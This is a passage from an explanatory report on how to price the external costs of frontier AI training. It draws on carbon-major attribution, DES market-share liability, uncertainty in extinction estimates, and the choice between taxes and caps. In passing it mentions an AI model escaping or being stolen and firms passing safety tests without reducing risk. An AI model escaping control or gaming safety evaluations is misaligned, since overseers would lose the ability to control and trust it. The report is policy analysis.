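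By this method, Chevron's emissions caused about $2 trillion in losses, with a 90% range from $0.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion. The 111 producers together caused $28 trillion. These are last-added charges, but here their sum is close to the joint loss. The separate losses for the top five companies add up to $9.4 trillion, while removing all five at once gives about $9 trillion. Each additional percentage point of historical emissions causes about $834 billion in losses, whoever emits it. When harm is this close to proportional to emissions, the three rules give almost the same answer.

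The rules give different answers for the probability of a particular heatwave, which can rise much faster than temperature does. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate each producer's contribution in two ways and average the results. They remove the producer from a world in which all the others emitted, then add it to a world in which none of the 180 producers did. This average would be the Shapley value if there were only two producers, but with 180 it is an approximation because it leaves out every world in which some but not all of the others emitted. The approximation works well in practice. The contributions failed to reproduce the total probability for only one heatwave, in Cyprus in 2022, which the researchers dropped.

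Their results also show that a "but for" claim can mislead when many parties contribute. Emissions from even the smallest of the 180, a company called Elgaugol, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the preindustrial climate. Those heatwaves were so unlikely before that a tiny added probability produces a huge ratio, so the ratio doesn't mean that Elgaugol bears a large share of the blame.

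Both studies rest on choices that science can't settle:

- **Who answers for the customer.** The companies' totals include the emissions from burning the fuel they sold. Charging motorists in full for the same fuel would count it twice.
- **When to start counting.** For a company responsible for 5% of emissions, Callahan and Mankin put the losses at $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850. Starting in 1977, when ExxonMobil first made a successful projection of global warming, gives $3.3 trillion, and starting in 1990 gives $2.5 trillion.
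- **What rivals would have done.** Callahan and Mankin hold the oil trade constant, so if Chevron had never pumped its oil, nobody else would have pumped more. That is a reasonable convention for sharing out past damage. It would be a poor way to predict what closing Chevron would achieve.

This work is possible because carbon dioxide mixes evenly in the air, producers' records go back to 1854, and the damage has already begun. AI has no standard unit or comparable records, and any estimate of how much developers' risks overlap is a guess. The convention about rivals also matters more for AI, because a rival may soon train an equivalent model.

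Even in climate policy, attribution has produced few payments. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded anywhere and none had led to liability damages. Callahan and Mankin point to Vermont, where legislators passed a "polluter pays" law that does not depend on a lawsuit.

### Market-share liability

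Courts have occasionally divided damages without knowing who caused which injury. Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold diethylstilbestrol (DES) to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer a decade or more later, when it was usually impossible to find out which company had made their mothers' pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California started from an older case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one shot hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court had held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could clear himself. That reasoning did not fit the drug DES, because both hunters were in court, whereas about 200 companies had made DES and the one responsible might not have been among the five in the appeal. The court therefore extended the older rule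 so that each producer pays in proportion to the share of the market it supplied, according to the case summary *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*.

New York adopted a similar rule for nearly 500 pending cases in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*, but used shares of the national market. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, liability there rests on the risk that each manufacturer created for the public, so a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy can't avoid liability by proving that it did not make a particular woman's pills. In California, by contrast, a company left the *Sindell* case after showing that it had not made DES until after the plaintiff was born.

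New York's version of market-share liability is close to a charge for expected harm, but market share measures risk only if every unit sold is equally dangerous. DES came close to meeting this condition because every company used the same formula. New York's courts refused to extend the rule to lead paint for four reasons, listed in LexPlug's *Brenner v. American Cyanamid Co*, and all four are also problems for applying it to AI.

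| What was missing for lead paint | DES | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| An interchangeable product | Same formula from every maker | Models differ in capability and safeguards |
| A short, known period of exposure | One pregnancy | Often unclear for stolen or downloaded weights |
| Control of the risk by the manufacturer | Largely the drug makers | Shared with deploying companies and users |
| A distinctive injury | A rare cancer in daughters | Fraud looks much the same with or without AI |

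The last row means that an analyst has to estimate how much of the loss is due to AI before dividing that part among developers. Market shares can also be hard to establish. In Quimbee's summary of *Matter of DES Market Share Litigation*, the two sides hotly disputed the manufacturers' shares and planned to call many expert witnesses, even though the drug was sold by the pill.

Some AI harms may be easier to trace to a developer than DES injuries were to a manufacturer, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what each customer asked for. If investigators can identify the model behind a crime, ordinary liability works and market shares aren't needed. A market-share rule would be most useful for models that people download and run themselves, but the market for those models is also the hardest to measure.

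### Compute, revenue, users or market share

A government might still use a simple measure to divide the cost among developers. Suppose an industry has three developers. One trains the largest models and sells them to businesses, another runs a cheap chatbot for the public, and the third publishes its model weights and earns almost nothing. Together they must cover $3 billion a year in harm from fraud.

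| Measure | Business supplier | Public chatbot | Open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 60% ($1.8 billion) | 25% ($750 million) | 15% ($450 million) |
| Revenue | 50% ($1.5 billion) | 49% ($1.47 billion) | 1% ($30 million) |
| Registered users | 20% ($600 million) | 75% ($2.25 billion) | 5% ($150 million) |
| Market share, counting all tokens from anyone's copy | 15% ($450 million) | 45% ($1.35 billion) | 40% ($1.2 billion) |

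The open-weight publisher's bill varies by a factor of 40 depending on how the cost is divided. Its bill is smallest when the cost is divided by revenue, although downloads may put its model in the hands of people whom the other two developers would turn away. Dividing by number of users favours a supplier with a few large customers, even if those customers serve millions of people. Dividing by compute favours developers that copy or refine other companies' models over those that train their own from scratch. Counting the tokens generated by every copy of a model would be closest to the DES rule, but nobody can do that for downloaded models.

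Faivre and Cen mention exempting open-weight models from a tax on profit-driven harms. The exemption makes sense if the harm grows with a firm's earnings. But if it also applied to a tax on misuse, developers wouldn't be charged for open-weight releases, which they can't withdraw.

All four measures also weaken the reward for being careful. If the business supplier pays half of the industry's bill based on its revenue, a safeguard that prevents $100 million of fraud saves it only $50 million, so it will reject the safeguard if it costs $60 million. The open-weight publisher would save just $1 million. Dividing a bill by market share is acceptable for compensating victims once the harm is over, but it is a poor way to prevent future harm.

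### When one developer's work becomes part of another's risk

Developers also affect risk through what others learn or take from them. Suppose one developer publishes a training method, and another uses it in a model that causes $1 billion of harm. Without the method, the model would have caused $200 million. The publisher would cause no harm alone but adds $800 million to the harm from the other developer's model. The Shapley value averages these two contributions, so it assigns $400 million of the harm to the publisher and the remaining $600 million to the model's developer.

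Real cases are much harder, because hundreds of other developers may have used the same method, some of them to build defences. Another laboratory might have published it a month later. There is also no obvious date at which to stop tracing contributions back. Nearly every current language model, for example, depends on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Choosing a cut-off date is similar to Callahan and Mankin's choice between 1850, 1977 and 1990.

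Under Sammet and Wale's proposed tax on training, a developer that builds on an existing model must include the original model's data in the calculation, so that nobody can avoid tax by training a large model in many small steps. If the tax rises in proportion to the data, each developer pays only for the data it adds. If it rises more steeply, the later developer pays extra for starting from a powerful model. Suppose the tax is the square of the amount of data, and the model's size stays the same. The original developer trains on 10 units and pays 100. Another developer adds 2 units and pays 12² − 10² = 44, although it would have paid only 4 to train on 2 units from scratch.

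This calculation largely leaves out distillation. Sammet and Wale suggest defining a new model as one whose weights start out random or all equal. A distilled model that starts from random weights would meet that definition, so its developer would owe nothing for the larger model's training. Including distillation would require also counting the outputs the model imitates, which could be difficult to enforce if its developer collected them secretly through ordinary customer accounts.

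A developer whose model weights are stolen is a victim of crime, which raises the question of whether it should pay for the harm that follows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that thieves copy a model and do $10 billion of harm with it, for an expected harm of $1 billion. The developer could spend $500 million on security to cut the chance to 2%, preventing $800 million of expected harm. If it has to pay for the full expected harm in advance, it has reason to spend the money. But if it pays only half, because the thief is held responsible for the rest, the added security saves it only $400 million, so it does not make the investment.

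The developer should be charged for the whole $1 billion, even though the thieves are more to blame, because a corrective charge is meant to make each party take account of all the harm it can prevent. If a court later fines the thieves too, the total may exceed the harm. That is acceptable for a corrective charge, though it would be a mistake in a compensation scheme, where victims should recover their losses only once.

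### Should safety work earn a credit?

If a developer's charge depends on the estimated risk of its model, safety work that makes only that model less dangerous needs no separate credit. The charge already falls when the risk does, so a credit would reward the same improvement twice. Under a flat charge per unit of compute, a credit may be the only reward for such work.

The case for crediting a developer's work is stronger when other developers can use it. Suppose one developer publishes a way to detect dangerous behaviour, and this lowers the extinction risk from each of ten rival runs by one in ten million. If we count only American lives, this prevents $340 million of expected harm per run, or $3.4 billion in total. The developer captures none of this benefit, just as it would bear almost none of the harm if it published a dangerous method.

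The effect is hard to measure. Crediting developers for money spent is simple, but it rewards expensive research as much as useful research, and they would have done some of the work anyway. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on safety tests, but warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. Better safety can also encourage developers to race harder, as in Gan's model, so the rivals may use up part of the $3.4 billion by building more powerful systems.

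Sammet and Wale suggest spending some of the revenue from their tax on safety research. With grants, the government would not have to calculate each company's credit, and it could require recipients to publish their findings. Someone would still have to judge which research reduces risk, but a mistaken grant would only waste money, while a mistaken credit can also make a dangerous training run cheaper.

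## Why do estimates differ by orders of magnitude?

Depending on the assumptions, one frontier training run could bring outsiders a net benefit of about $200 million or impose a cost of $1.1 quadrillion, roughly nine times the world's yearly economic output. The range is so wide because the calculation multiplies several uncertain numbers. Some of the uncertainty is about facts, but more comes from disagreement about whose lives count and what a run should be compared with.

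### Three estimates for one run

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk of extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Part of that risk due to this run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if extinction happens | $3.4 quadrillion | $82 quadrillion | $1,080 quadrillion |
| Expected loss from extinction | $1.3 billion | $2.5 trillion | $1.1 quadrillion |
| Everyday damage | $30 million | $300 million | $2.5 billion |
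| Benefits to outsiders | $44 billion | $4.4 billion | None |
| Share of all these effects left after allowing for rivals | 0.5% | 10% | 100% |
| Marginal external cost | −$210 million | $250 billion | $1.1 quadrillion |

The total risks are the median estimates from superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament and from AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which the table treats as equal to extinction. The loss includes only living Americans in the low case and everyone alive in the middle case, and the high case adds future generations, discounted at 0.1% a year.

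Everyday damage is a tenth of yearly US fraud losses due to AI, assuming the run's model accounts for a tenth of all AI use and is replaced after a year. The low case uses the $44 billion in benefits derived earlier from Nordhaus's average for past innovations. The middle case counts a tenth of that, since much of the gain goes to paying customers.

In the low case, a rival would have made the same model three months later, so only 0.5% of the effects remain. In the middle case, there is a 10% chance that no rival would have made it, and in the high case, no rival would have made it. All three cases leave out the developer's own share of the loss, which is tiny for extinction, and assume that the developer pays no compensation.

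The middle estimate works out as follows:

1. Expected loss from extinction: 3% × 1/1,000 × $82 quadrillion = $2.46 trillion.
2. Plus $0.3 billion of everyday damage, minus $4.4 billion of benefits: about $2.456 trillion.
3. Times 10% to allow for rivals: about $246 billion.

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is about $2,500 per 10^18 FLOP. The three values in that row are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the total risk comes from one run, so this figure is not a best guess.

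The low estimate is negative because the $44 billion of benefits exceeds the $1.3 billion of expected loss. Without the benefits, the estimate would be a cost of about $7 million.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle estimate and changes one input at a time to its value in the low or the high case.

| Input changed | Result with the low-case value | Result with the high-case value | Ratio |
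|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if extinction happens | $9.8 billion | $3.2 trillion | 330 |
| Allowance for rivals | $12 billion | $2.5 trillion | 200 |
| Part of the risk due to this run | $24 billion | $2.5 trillion | 100 |
| Total risk | $31 billion | $820 billion | 27 |
| Benefits to outsiders | $242 billion | $246 billion | 1.02 |
| Everyday damage | $246 billion | $246 billion | 1.001 |

The ranking depends on the range used for each input. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives and no discounting, the middle run would cost $300 quadrillion, and the value of the loss would affect the result more than any other input. Using Grilo's estimate for war as a guide to AI would put the total risk at about five in a trillion, and total risk would then have the largest effect of any input in the table.

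The effect of changing an assumption also depends on the starting estimate. From the low estimate, raising the total risk to 10% or the loss to $82 quadrillion still leaves a net benefit, but removing the benefits turns the result into a net cost. Assuming that no rival would have made the model increases the net benefit from $210 million to $43 billion, because the allowance for rivals can change the size of the result but never its sign.

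### Multiplying uncertain numbers

The low and high estimates set every input to an extreme at the same time, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the inputs were independent. Suppose that three independent inputs each follow a lognormal curve with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.1 to 10, or two orders of magnitude. Multiplying the three bottom values, and then the three top values, gives a range of six orders. But a high value for one input often meets a low value for another, so the 90% range of the product is narrower:

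√(2² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.5 orders of magnitude

That is a factor of about 2,900 instead of a million.

The median of the product is still 1, but its mean is much higher, because a lognormal curve can rise much further above its median than it can fall below it. For any lognormal quantity,

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For each input σ is 1.4, which makes its mean 2.7 times its median. The mean of the product is 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7, or about 19 times its median.

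A tax equal to the expected cost is set at the mean. If the median cost of a run is $10 million, the tax is $190 million, and there is an 89% chance that the true cost is lower than the tax. The highest 1% of possible costs account for more than half of the mean, while the bottom half accounts for less than 1%. The mean is still the right rate if the distribution is right, since a tax of $10 million would ignore most of the expected harm. But the rate depends mainly on the part of the distribution with the least evidence behind it.

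Small technical choices about how to treat the tail therefore have large effects. Dropping the top 1% of possibilities would cut the tax from $190 million to about $88 million. When US officials estimated the social cost of carbon, they ran 10,000 simulations with each of three models, discarded the extreme values and averaged the rest, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*.

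Greater uncertainty about the inputs also raises the tax. If the 90% range of one input widens from two orders of magnitude to three, the median cost stays at $10 million, but the mean cost, and therefore the tax, rises from $190 million to $640 million. A developer and a regulator could agree on the typical value of every input and still disagree more than threefold about the tax because one is more confident in those values.

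The product of the four inputs in the three estimates spans about 8.2 orders of magnitude between setting every input to its low end and setting every input to its high end. If the inputs were independent and lognormal, with those ends as their 90% ranges, the product's 90% range would span about 4.2 orders of magnitude. The actual spread is probably in between, because the inputs are unlikely to be independent. For example, someone who thinks advanced AI is very hard to control may give a high total risk and also attribute a large part of it to the leading run.

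An analyst also should not average the value of the loss across moral views as if it were an unknown fact. Giving 1% weight to the view that 10^16 future lives count in full, and 99% to the view that only living people count, would make the average loss about 12,000 times larger than if only living people counted. The tax would then depend almost entirely on whichever moral view implies the largest loss.

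### What the existing rough figures measure

No published figure covers all the terms in the calculation. The existing rough figures mostly measure something else, such as the price of cancelling a risk or the fine that would deter people. Where possible, it helps to convert them into a price for a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction.

*How large should an extinction bounty be?* is a page on Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes fining people who develop frontier AI and paying the money to whoever catches them. Its formula multiplies $10 million by 8.2 billion people and by the chance of extinction, which gives $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance. The site calls this a lower bound because it leaves out future generations. The formula requires a probability of extinction for each activity, which the site does not estimate.

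The site doesn't recommend fines that large. It argues that $1 million per person would be enough to deter talented people with other career options, provided that bounty hunters could claim it again if the work continued. Under the site's formula, a $1 million fine corresponds to only a one in 82 billion chance of extinction. Because the fine is set by its effect on behaviour, it isn't an estimate of the damage.

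Similarly, Sammet and Wale first chose the $1 billion charge in their proposed training tax, about 200 times the cost of training ChatGPT, and then worked backwards to a rate. If the lives of everyone alive are valued at $82 quadrillion, $1 billion is the expected loss from a risk of about one in 82 million of killing everyone, but they don't claim that ChatGPT created such a risk.

One forum post proposes a corrective charge of about $45,000 a year for each AI researcher. It starts from a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that an extra $10 million could remove 1% of the existential risk from AI. The post scales this up to $1 billion to remove all of the risk, then divides that sum among 20,000 researchers. (The division gives $50,000, and a single payment of $1 billion would not justify an annual charge.) The charge is based on the cost of offsetting the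 risk. If the total risk is 3%, $1 billion would remove 30,000 one-in-a-million chances of extinction, at about $33,000 each.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, another forum post, estimates that one more person working on AI safety reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by 49 in a million. If a 40-year career costs $4 million, each one-in-a-million reduction costs about $82,000. The post describes its models as extremely naive and assumes the total risk exceeds 20%.

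These offset prices are about a million times lower than the $82 billion value of the lives at risk. The middle run above adds three one-in-a-million chances of extinction, so if the offset prices were right, a donation of $100,000 to $250,000 would cancel $246 billion of expected harm. The offset estimates are probably far too optimistic, although a neglected field may offer some extraordinary bargains. This would be hard to check, since *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates randomised trials of such work as impossible. An offset price is also the external cost only if somebody buys the offset, because otherwise outsiders still bear the full risk.

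Some people have calculated offsets for their own use of AI. Ladish (2023), in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, planned to spend $480 on a subscription over two years and donated the same amount to two organisations working on AI risk, without modelling the harm. *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* uses a model to estimate how much a subscription raises a company's valuation, how much more the company then spends, and what share of all frontier companies' spending this extra spending represents. It multiplies this share by the cost of offsetting the harm all those companies do.

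The mean result is 87 cents of donations per dollar of subscription, but the median is 6 cents. For Ladish's $480, the mean gives $418 and the median $29. The mean is about 15 times the median, close to the ratio of 19 in the lognormal example. Most of the difference comes from a small chance of a very high offset cost. Neither figure can be converted into a price per unit of risk, because the model, by design, does not estimate how much risk each dollar of company spending creates.

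A newer model, from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), measures the cost of safety in lost services. In it, a developer moves computing from customers to safety research during 18 months of very rapid progress. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of average service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder version. If the service were worth an illustrative $100 billion a month, averting a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would cost about $0.9 million in the main version and $1.9 million in the milder one.

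| Figure | What it measures | Price of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction Bounties' formula | Value of the lives at risk | $82 billion |
| Gan, at $100 billion a month for services | Cost of reducing risk with more safety computing | $0.9 million to $1.9 million |
| Forum post on safety careers | Cost of offsetting risk by hiring | About $82,000 |
| Forum charge per researcher | Cost of offsetting risk by donating | About $33,000 |
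| Sammet and Wale | A deterrent charge | None |
| Subscription offsets | A donation per dollar spent | None |

External costs have been measured only for harms other than the risk from a training run. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates the damage from air pollution and greenhouse gases caused by the electricity use of about 2,800 US data centres. It combines data on each site with records of the power grid and its emissions, then applies the social cost of carbon. No comparable records exist for the risk from a training run.

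### Facts, values and definitions

Evidence could narrow some of the disagreement. Larger laboratory trials would help show how misuse risk rises with compute, though they would reveal little about loss of control. A random sample of fraud complaints would show how often criminals use AI.

The facts that are easiest to establish affect the estimate least. Moving everyday damage, such as fraud, from its lowest value to its highest changes the middle estimate by only 0.1%. Better fraud records would matter much more to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible, because everyday damage would then be almost the whole cost.

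No experiment can show whether the loss of future people is bad, or whether a death in Lagos should count for as much as one in Indiana. Discounting depends partly on facts about future growth and how long humanity is likely to last, but ρ, the rate of pure time preference, is a value judgment. Lowering ρ from 2% to 0.1% raises the estimated loss from $132 quadrillion to $1,080 quadrillion.

Estimates also differ because analysts define the cost differently. They can compare the run with a world where only that run is missing, or with one where every developer holds back. The right comparison depends on the decision at hand, whereas whether a rival would train the same model is a hard factual question. In the earlier example of two developers with overlapping risks, the last-added rule assigned each developer a third as much cost as the Shapley value did, using the same facts. Costs per FLOP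 can also differ widely just because one analyst used an older rate and ignored later gains in efficiency.

If evidence settled the total risk and this run's share of it at their middle values, the estimates would still range from about $490 million to $32 trillion, depending on the value of the loss and the allowance for rivals. If everyone instead agreed to value the loss at $82 quadrillion and to count 10% of the effects after allowing for rivals, the estimates would range from $2.7 billion to $8.2 trillion. The value of the loss and the allowance for rivals therefore account for more of the spread than the total risk and this run's share do, although the allowance depends on what rivals would do, which is also a factual question.

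### The spread for carbon and Pindyck's criticism

Estimates of the social cost of carbon also vary, but much less. *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,823 published estimates with a survey of the researchers behind them to build a distribution that matches the experts' views on how the models should work. The median is $185 a tonne, the mean is $284, and the 90% range runs from $32 to $874. The top of the range is 27 times the bottom, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the mean is only about 1.5 times the median.

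Even this range may overstate how much climate economists know. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, argues that the equations linking temperature to economic damage have no clear basis in theory or data. Yet the result depends largely on the risk of extreme damage, about which the models reveal little. In his view, a complex model "throws a curtain over our lack of knowledge", because readers may mistake the modeller's opinions, built into the equations, for findings.

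Models of AI risk are open to the same criticism. Gan calculates that customers should pay for extra safety computing if they would receive more than 63.5% of all computing once the period of rapid progress ends. The figure is given to three digits, but the scenario behind it assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is a judgment. Gan says so, but a reader who sees only the 63.5% could easily mistake it for a measurement.

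Pindyck's alternative is to ask experts about outcomes and leave out the mechanisms. No expert could say what would happen if the world emitted one tonne less, so he estimates an average cost instead:

average social cost of carbon = present value of losses avoided ÷ present value of emissions avoided

He asked experts how likely climate change was to reduce world GDP in 50 years by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. He also asked how fast emissions would have to fall to make a loss of 20% or more almost impossible. In his worked example, preventing the worst outcomes is worth 1.18 times current world GDP and requires avoiding about 33 times current yearly emissions. If world GDP is about $80 trillion and yearly emissions are about 40 billion tonnes, the average cost is about $71 a tonne.

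Pindyck contacted 6,833 researchers with highly cited climate publications and kept 534 usable responses after removing outliers. Among respondents for whom he could calculate an individual cost, the average was $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists. About a third of these individual costs were below $100, while a few exceeded $1,000. He applied the same 3% discount rate to everyone, so the disagreement came mainly from the probabilities they gave for severe damage. When he kept only respondents who were fairly confident and removed more outliers, the estimate fell to between $67 and $86, but he declined to name a single correct value.

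For AI, researchers could use a survey to ask how likely extinction is and how many frontier runs the world would have to forgo to make it very unlikely. If the answers were 3% and 1,000 runs, the average cost would be 3% × $82 quadrillion ÷ 1,000, or about $2.5 trillion a run. That is ten times the middle estimate, because when every developer holds back, no rival does the forgone run instead. The average suits decisions about the whole industry, such as a treaty, but a tax based on it could be far too high or too low for a single run. Pindyck acknowledges a similar limit for carbon. He presents the average as a guide for long-run policy, while a marginal cost can in principle set today's tax if emissions are already on the best path.

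A survey would also reflect the disagreement among AI forecasters. The medians used in the three estimates differ by a factor of 26, whereas the two groups Pindyck surveyed, economists and climate scientists, differed by a factor of less than two. Pindyck sees showing disagreement as an advantage of surveys, but it doesn't help a government choose between the answers.

There is also less agreement about the sign of the cost than there is for carbon. In an earlier Cato Institute article, Pindyck wrote that almost all economists accept that the social cost of carbon is positive, even if its size is uncertain. The low estimate above for a training run is negative.

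Howard and Sylvan (2016) accept much of Pindyck's complaint about carbon models but propose using experts' answers to calibrate the models rather than replace them. That would keep the marginal calculation, which is necessary for setting a tax on individual developers. For AI, experts could estimate the total risk, how it rises with compute and how rivals would probably respond, and a model could calculate how much risk one training run adds. The result would still rest on judgments, but readers could change any one of them and see how much the estimate changed.

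## What can an uncertain estimate be used for?

A government can't set a tax from an estimate that ranges from a net benefit of about $200 million to a cost of $1.1 quadrillion. But it can still check whether a proposed charge is clearly too high or too low, charge only for recorded damage, derive a price from a safety target, or limit training directly. Charging for recorded damage requires no judgment about the probability of a catastrophe, but the charge wouldn't cover the risk of one. The other three approaches require that judgment, though a rough one is sometimes enough.

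### Working backwards from a charge

Break-even analysis starts with a charge and asks how much harm would justify it. If extinction would cost $3.4 quadrillion, counting only American lives, a $1 billion charge on a training run is justified if the run adds at least

$1 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in 10 million

to the probability of extinction. A regulator then only has to decide whether the added risk is above or below that figure. The last column of the table assumes a 90% chance that a rival would have made the same run anyway.

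| Whose lives count | Loss | Break-even risk | Break-even risk allowing for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | 3 in 10 million | 3 in a million |
| Everyone alive | $82 quadrillion | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 8 million |
| Future generations too, discounted at 0.1% | $1,080 quadrillion | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 110 million |

Benefits to outsiders also raise the break-even risk. If a training run brings outsiders $4.4 billion in benefits, its expected harm must reach $5.4 billion to justify a $1 billion charge. If we count only Americans and ignore rivals, that corresponds to an added risk of 1.6 in a million.

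Probably no one can judge such small probabilities directly. It would take about 10 million similar runs without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the chance of one is below 3 in 10 million per run.

An analyst can split the probability into parts that are easier to think about. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a run produces a model capable of causing extinction, a 1% chance that such a model escapes or is stolen, and a 1-in-300 chance that nobody then stops it. The product is 3.3 in 10 million, just above break-even. But if each guess is three times too high, the true risk is 27 times lower.

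Another way is to ask what share of the total risk the run would have to account for. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, a run reaches break-even if it accounts for one part in 13,000 of the total. With 1,000 equally dangerous runs, each would account for 13 times that share. Someone who uses Grilo's estimate for war as a guide to AI would put the total risk so low that no run could justify the charge. Break-even analysis can settle a dispute when everyone's estimates fall on the same side of break-even, but people using these two estimates would still disagree about the charge.

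### Charging only for measured damage

A more cautious government could charge only for recorded damage, such as fraud, and deal with catastrophe through other rules. Similarly, a city that bans explosives from its tunnels can set a charge for the wear lorries cause to its roads without knowing the expected cost of an explosion.

If AI causes $3 billion of fraud a year and one model accounts for a tenth of all AI use, that model's developer would owe $300 million a year. Any harm missing from the records would add to that figure, so $300 million is a lower bound on harm. The external cost could be lower, because it also subtracts benefits to outsiders. Even the fraud figure depends partly on assumed values.

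The charge could also steer safety spending toward less valuable work. Suppose a developer can spend $50 million either on preventing $60 million of fraud or on halving a one-in-a-million chance that thieves use its model to cause extinction. Halving that chance is worth $1.7 billion to Americans, but only preventing fraud reduces the developer's charge. The rules against catastrophe therefore have to be strict enough to make developers do the safety work that doesn't reduce their charge.

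### Deriving the price from a target

Since 2009, the United Kingdom has instead based its carbon price on the cost of meeting an emissions target. In principle, officials rank the available measures from cheapest to most expensive, and the price is the cost per tonne of the last measure needed to meet the target. The calculation doesn't use an estimate of climate damage, though people may have considered that damage when they chose the target.

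For AI, the target would be an acceptable level of risk. Suppose frontier training carries a 100-in-a-million risk of extinction each year and a government decides to accept 10 in a million. In this invented example, the government needs all three of the following measures.

| Measure | Risk removed each year | Cost of removing one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Better protection against theft | 50 in a million | $10 million |
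| Longer testing | 30 in a million | $50 million |
| Delaying the largest runs | 10 in a million | $400 million |

The price is $400 million for each one-in-a-million chance, so a developer whose run still adds two in a million would pay $800 million. If the government accepted 20 in a million instead, it would not need the delay, and the price would fall to $50 million.

A risk of 10 in a million a year amounts to 82,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. The value of a life provides a check on the target. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $3.4 billion to Americans alone, so the target is too lax if a further reduction of that size would cost less. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, make a related criticism of the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, who favoured pollution targets because harm is hard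 to measure. Kaplow and Shavell argue that much of Baumol and Oates's case comes from treating the target as if it were society's real goal.

The larger problem for AI is that nobody can measure the present risk or how much a safety measure reduces it. Published rough estimates of the cost of removing a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe range from $33,000 to $1.9 million. These are average costs, but the price should equal the cost of the last measure needed.

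A government could instead define the target as something inspectors can check, such as whether a developer's security would stop a well-funded criminal gang. Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, gives a similar example from open-pit mining, where it is hard to record how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check whether a mine has adopted the required technology. The cost of meeting a security standard can also be measured, although someone would still have to judge how much risk the standard removes.

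### Limiting compute instead of pricing it

If a government knew all the costs and harms, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In 1974, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which does better when the government is unsure how much it would cost firms to cut back. With a tax, the government knows the price that firms will pay but not how much they will produce. With a cap, it knows the most they can produce but not what the limit will cost them. Written in terms of harm, his approximate result is

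advantage of a tax over a cap = (σ² ÷ 2c²) × (c − b)

where b is how much more harm each successive run does than the one before, c is how much more it costs to give up each successive run, and σ is the typical size of the government's error about that cost.

Suppose c is $1 billion and σ is $2 billion. A tax may then lead to about two runs too many or too few. If b is $0.1 billion, two extra runs do little more harm than the government planned for, and the tax is better than the cap by $1.8 billion. If b is $5 billion, the cap is better by $8 billion.

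For climate change, Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that a tax yields several times the expected net benefit of a cap. The reason, according to Weitzman (2018) in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, is that damage depends on the total carbon dioxide accumulated in the air, and any five or ten years of emissions are a tiny part of that total. Each extra tonne emitted in that period therefore does almost the same harm as the last, so b is close to zero.

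AI would be very different if its risk jumped at a threshold. In the earlier example of ten runs, the first run above 10^29 FLOP has an expected cost of $34 trillion. If the government charges $20 billion for it and the developer expects to earn $30 billion, the developer goes ahead. A limit just below 10^29 FLOP would stop the run however much the developer expected to earn.

This argument for a cap works only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the ten doublings, the expected harm per FLOP falls as runs get larger, as it does on the flattening curve, and a tax does better under the formula.

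Another argument for a cap doesn't depend on a threshold. Weitzman notes that the case for a cap is stronger when the activity is most valuable to firms at the times it is most harmful. The capabilities that make a model profitable may also make it dangerous, so a fixed tax could stop the harmless runs and let the most harmful ones through. By his formula, even if b is zero, a cap does better than a tax when each extra dollar a run would earn comes, on average, with more than 50 cents of extra expected harm.

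Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman compares a cap only with a tax at a single fixed rate. A government could instead publish a schedule in which the tax on each level of activity equals its expected harm. The firm knows its own costs, so it would choose the best level without the government knowing them. A cap is equivalent to a schedule with a tax of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive tax above it. Kaplow and Shavell assume that harm is largely unrelated to firms' costs, which is reasonable for many pollutants but doubtful for AI. They add that a suitably adjusted schedule would still beat a cap even if the two were related.

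For AI, a cap and a schedule may differ little in practice. No developer could pay $34 trillion, so a schedule that reflected the jump at the threshold would work as a ban on crossing it. The government would still need an estimate of expected harm to set the schedule below the threshold, but it would also need one to set a cap, since the best limit depends on the harm on either side.

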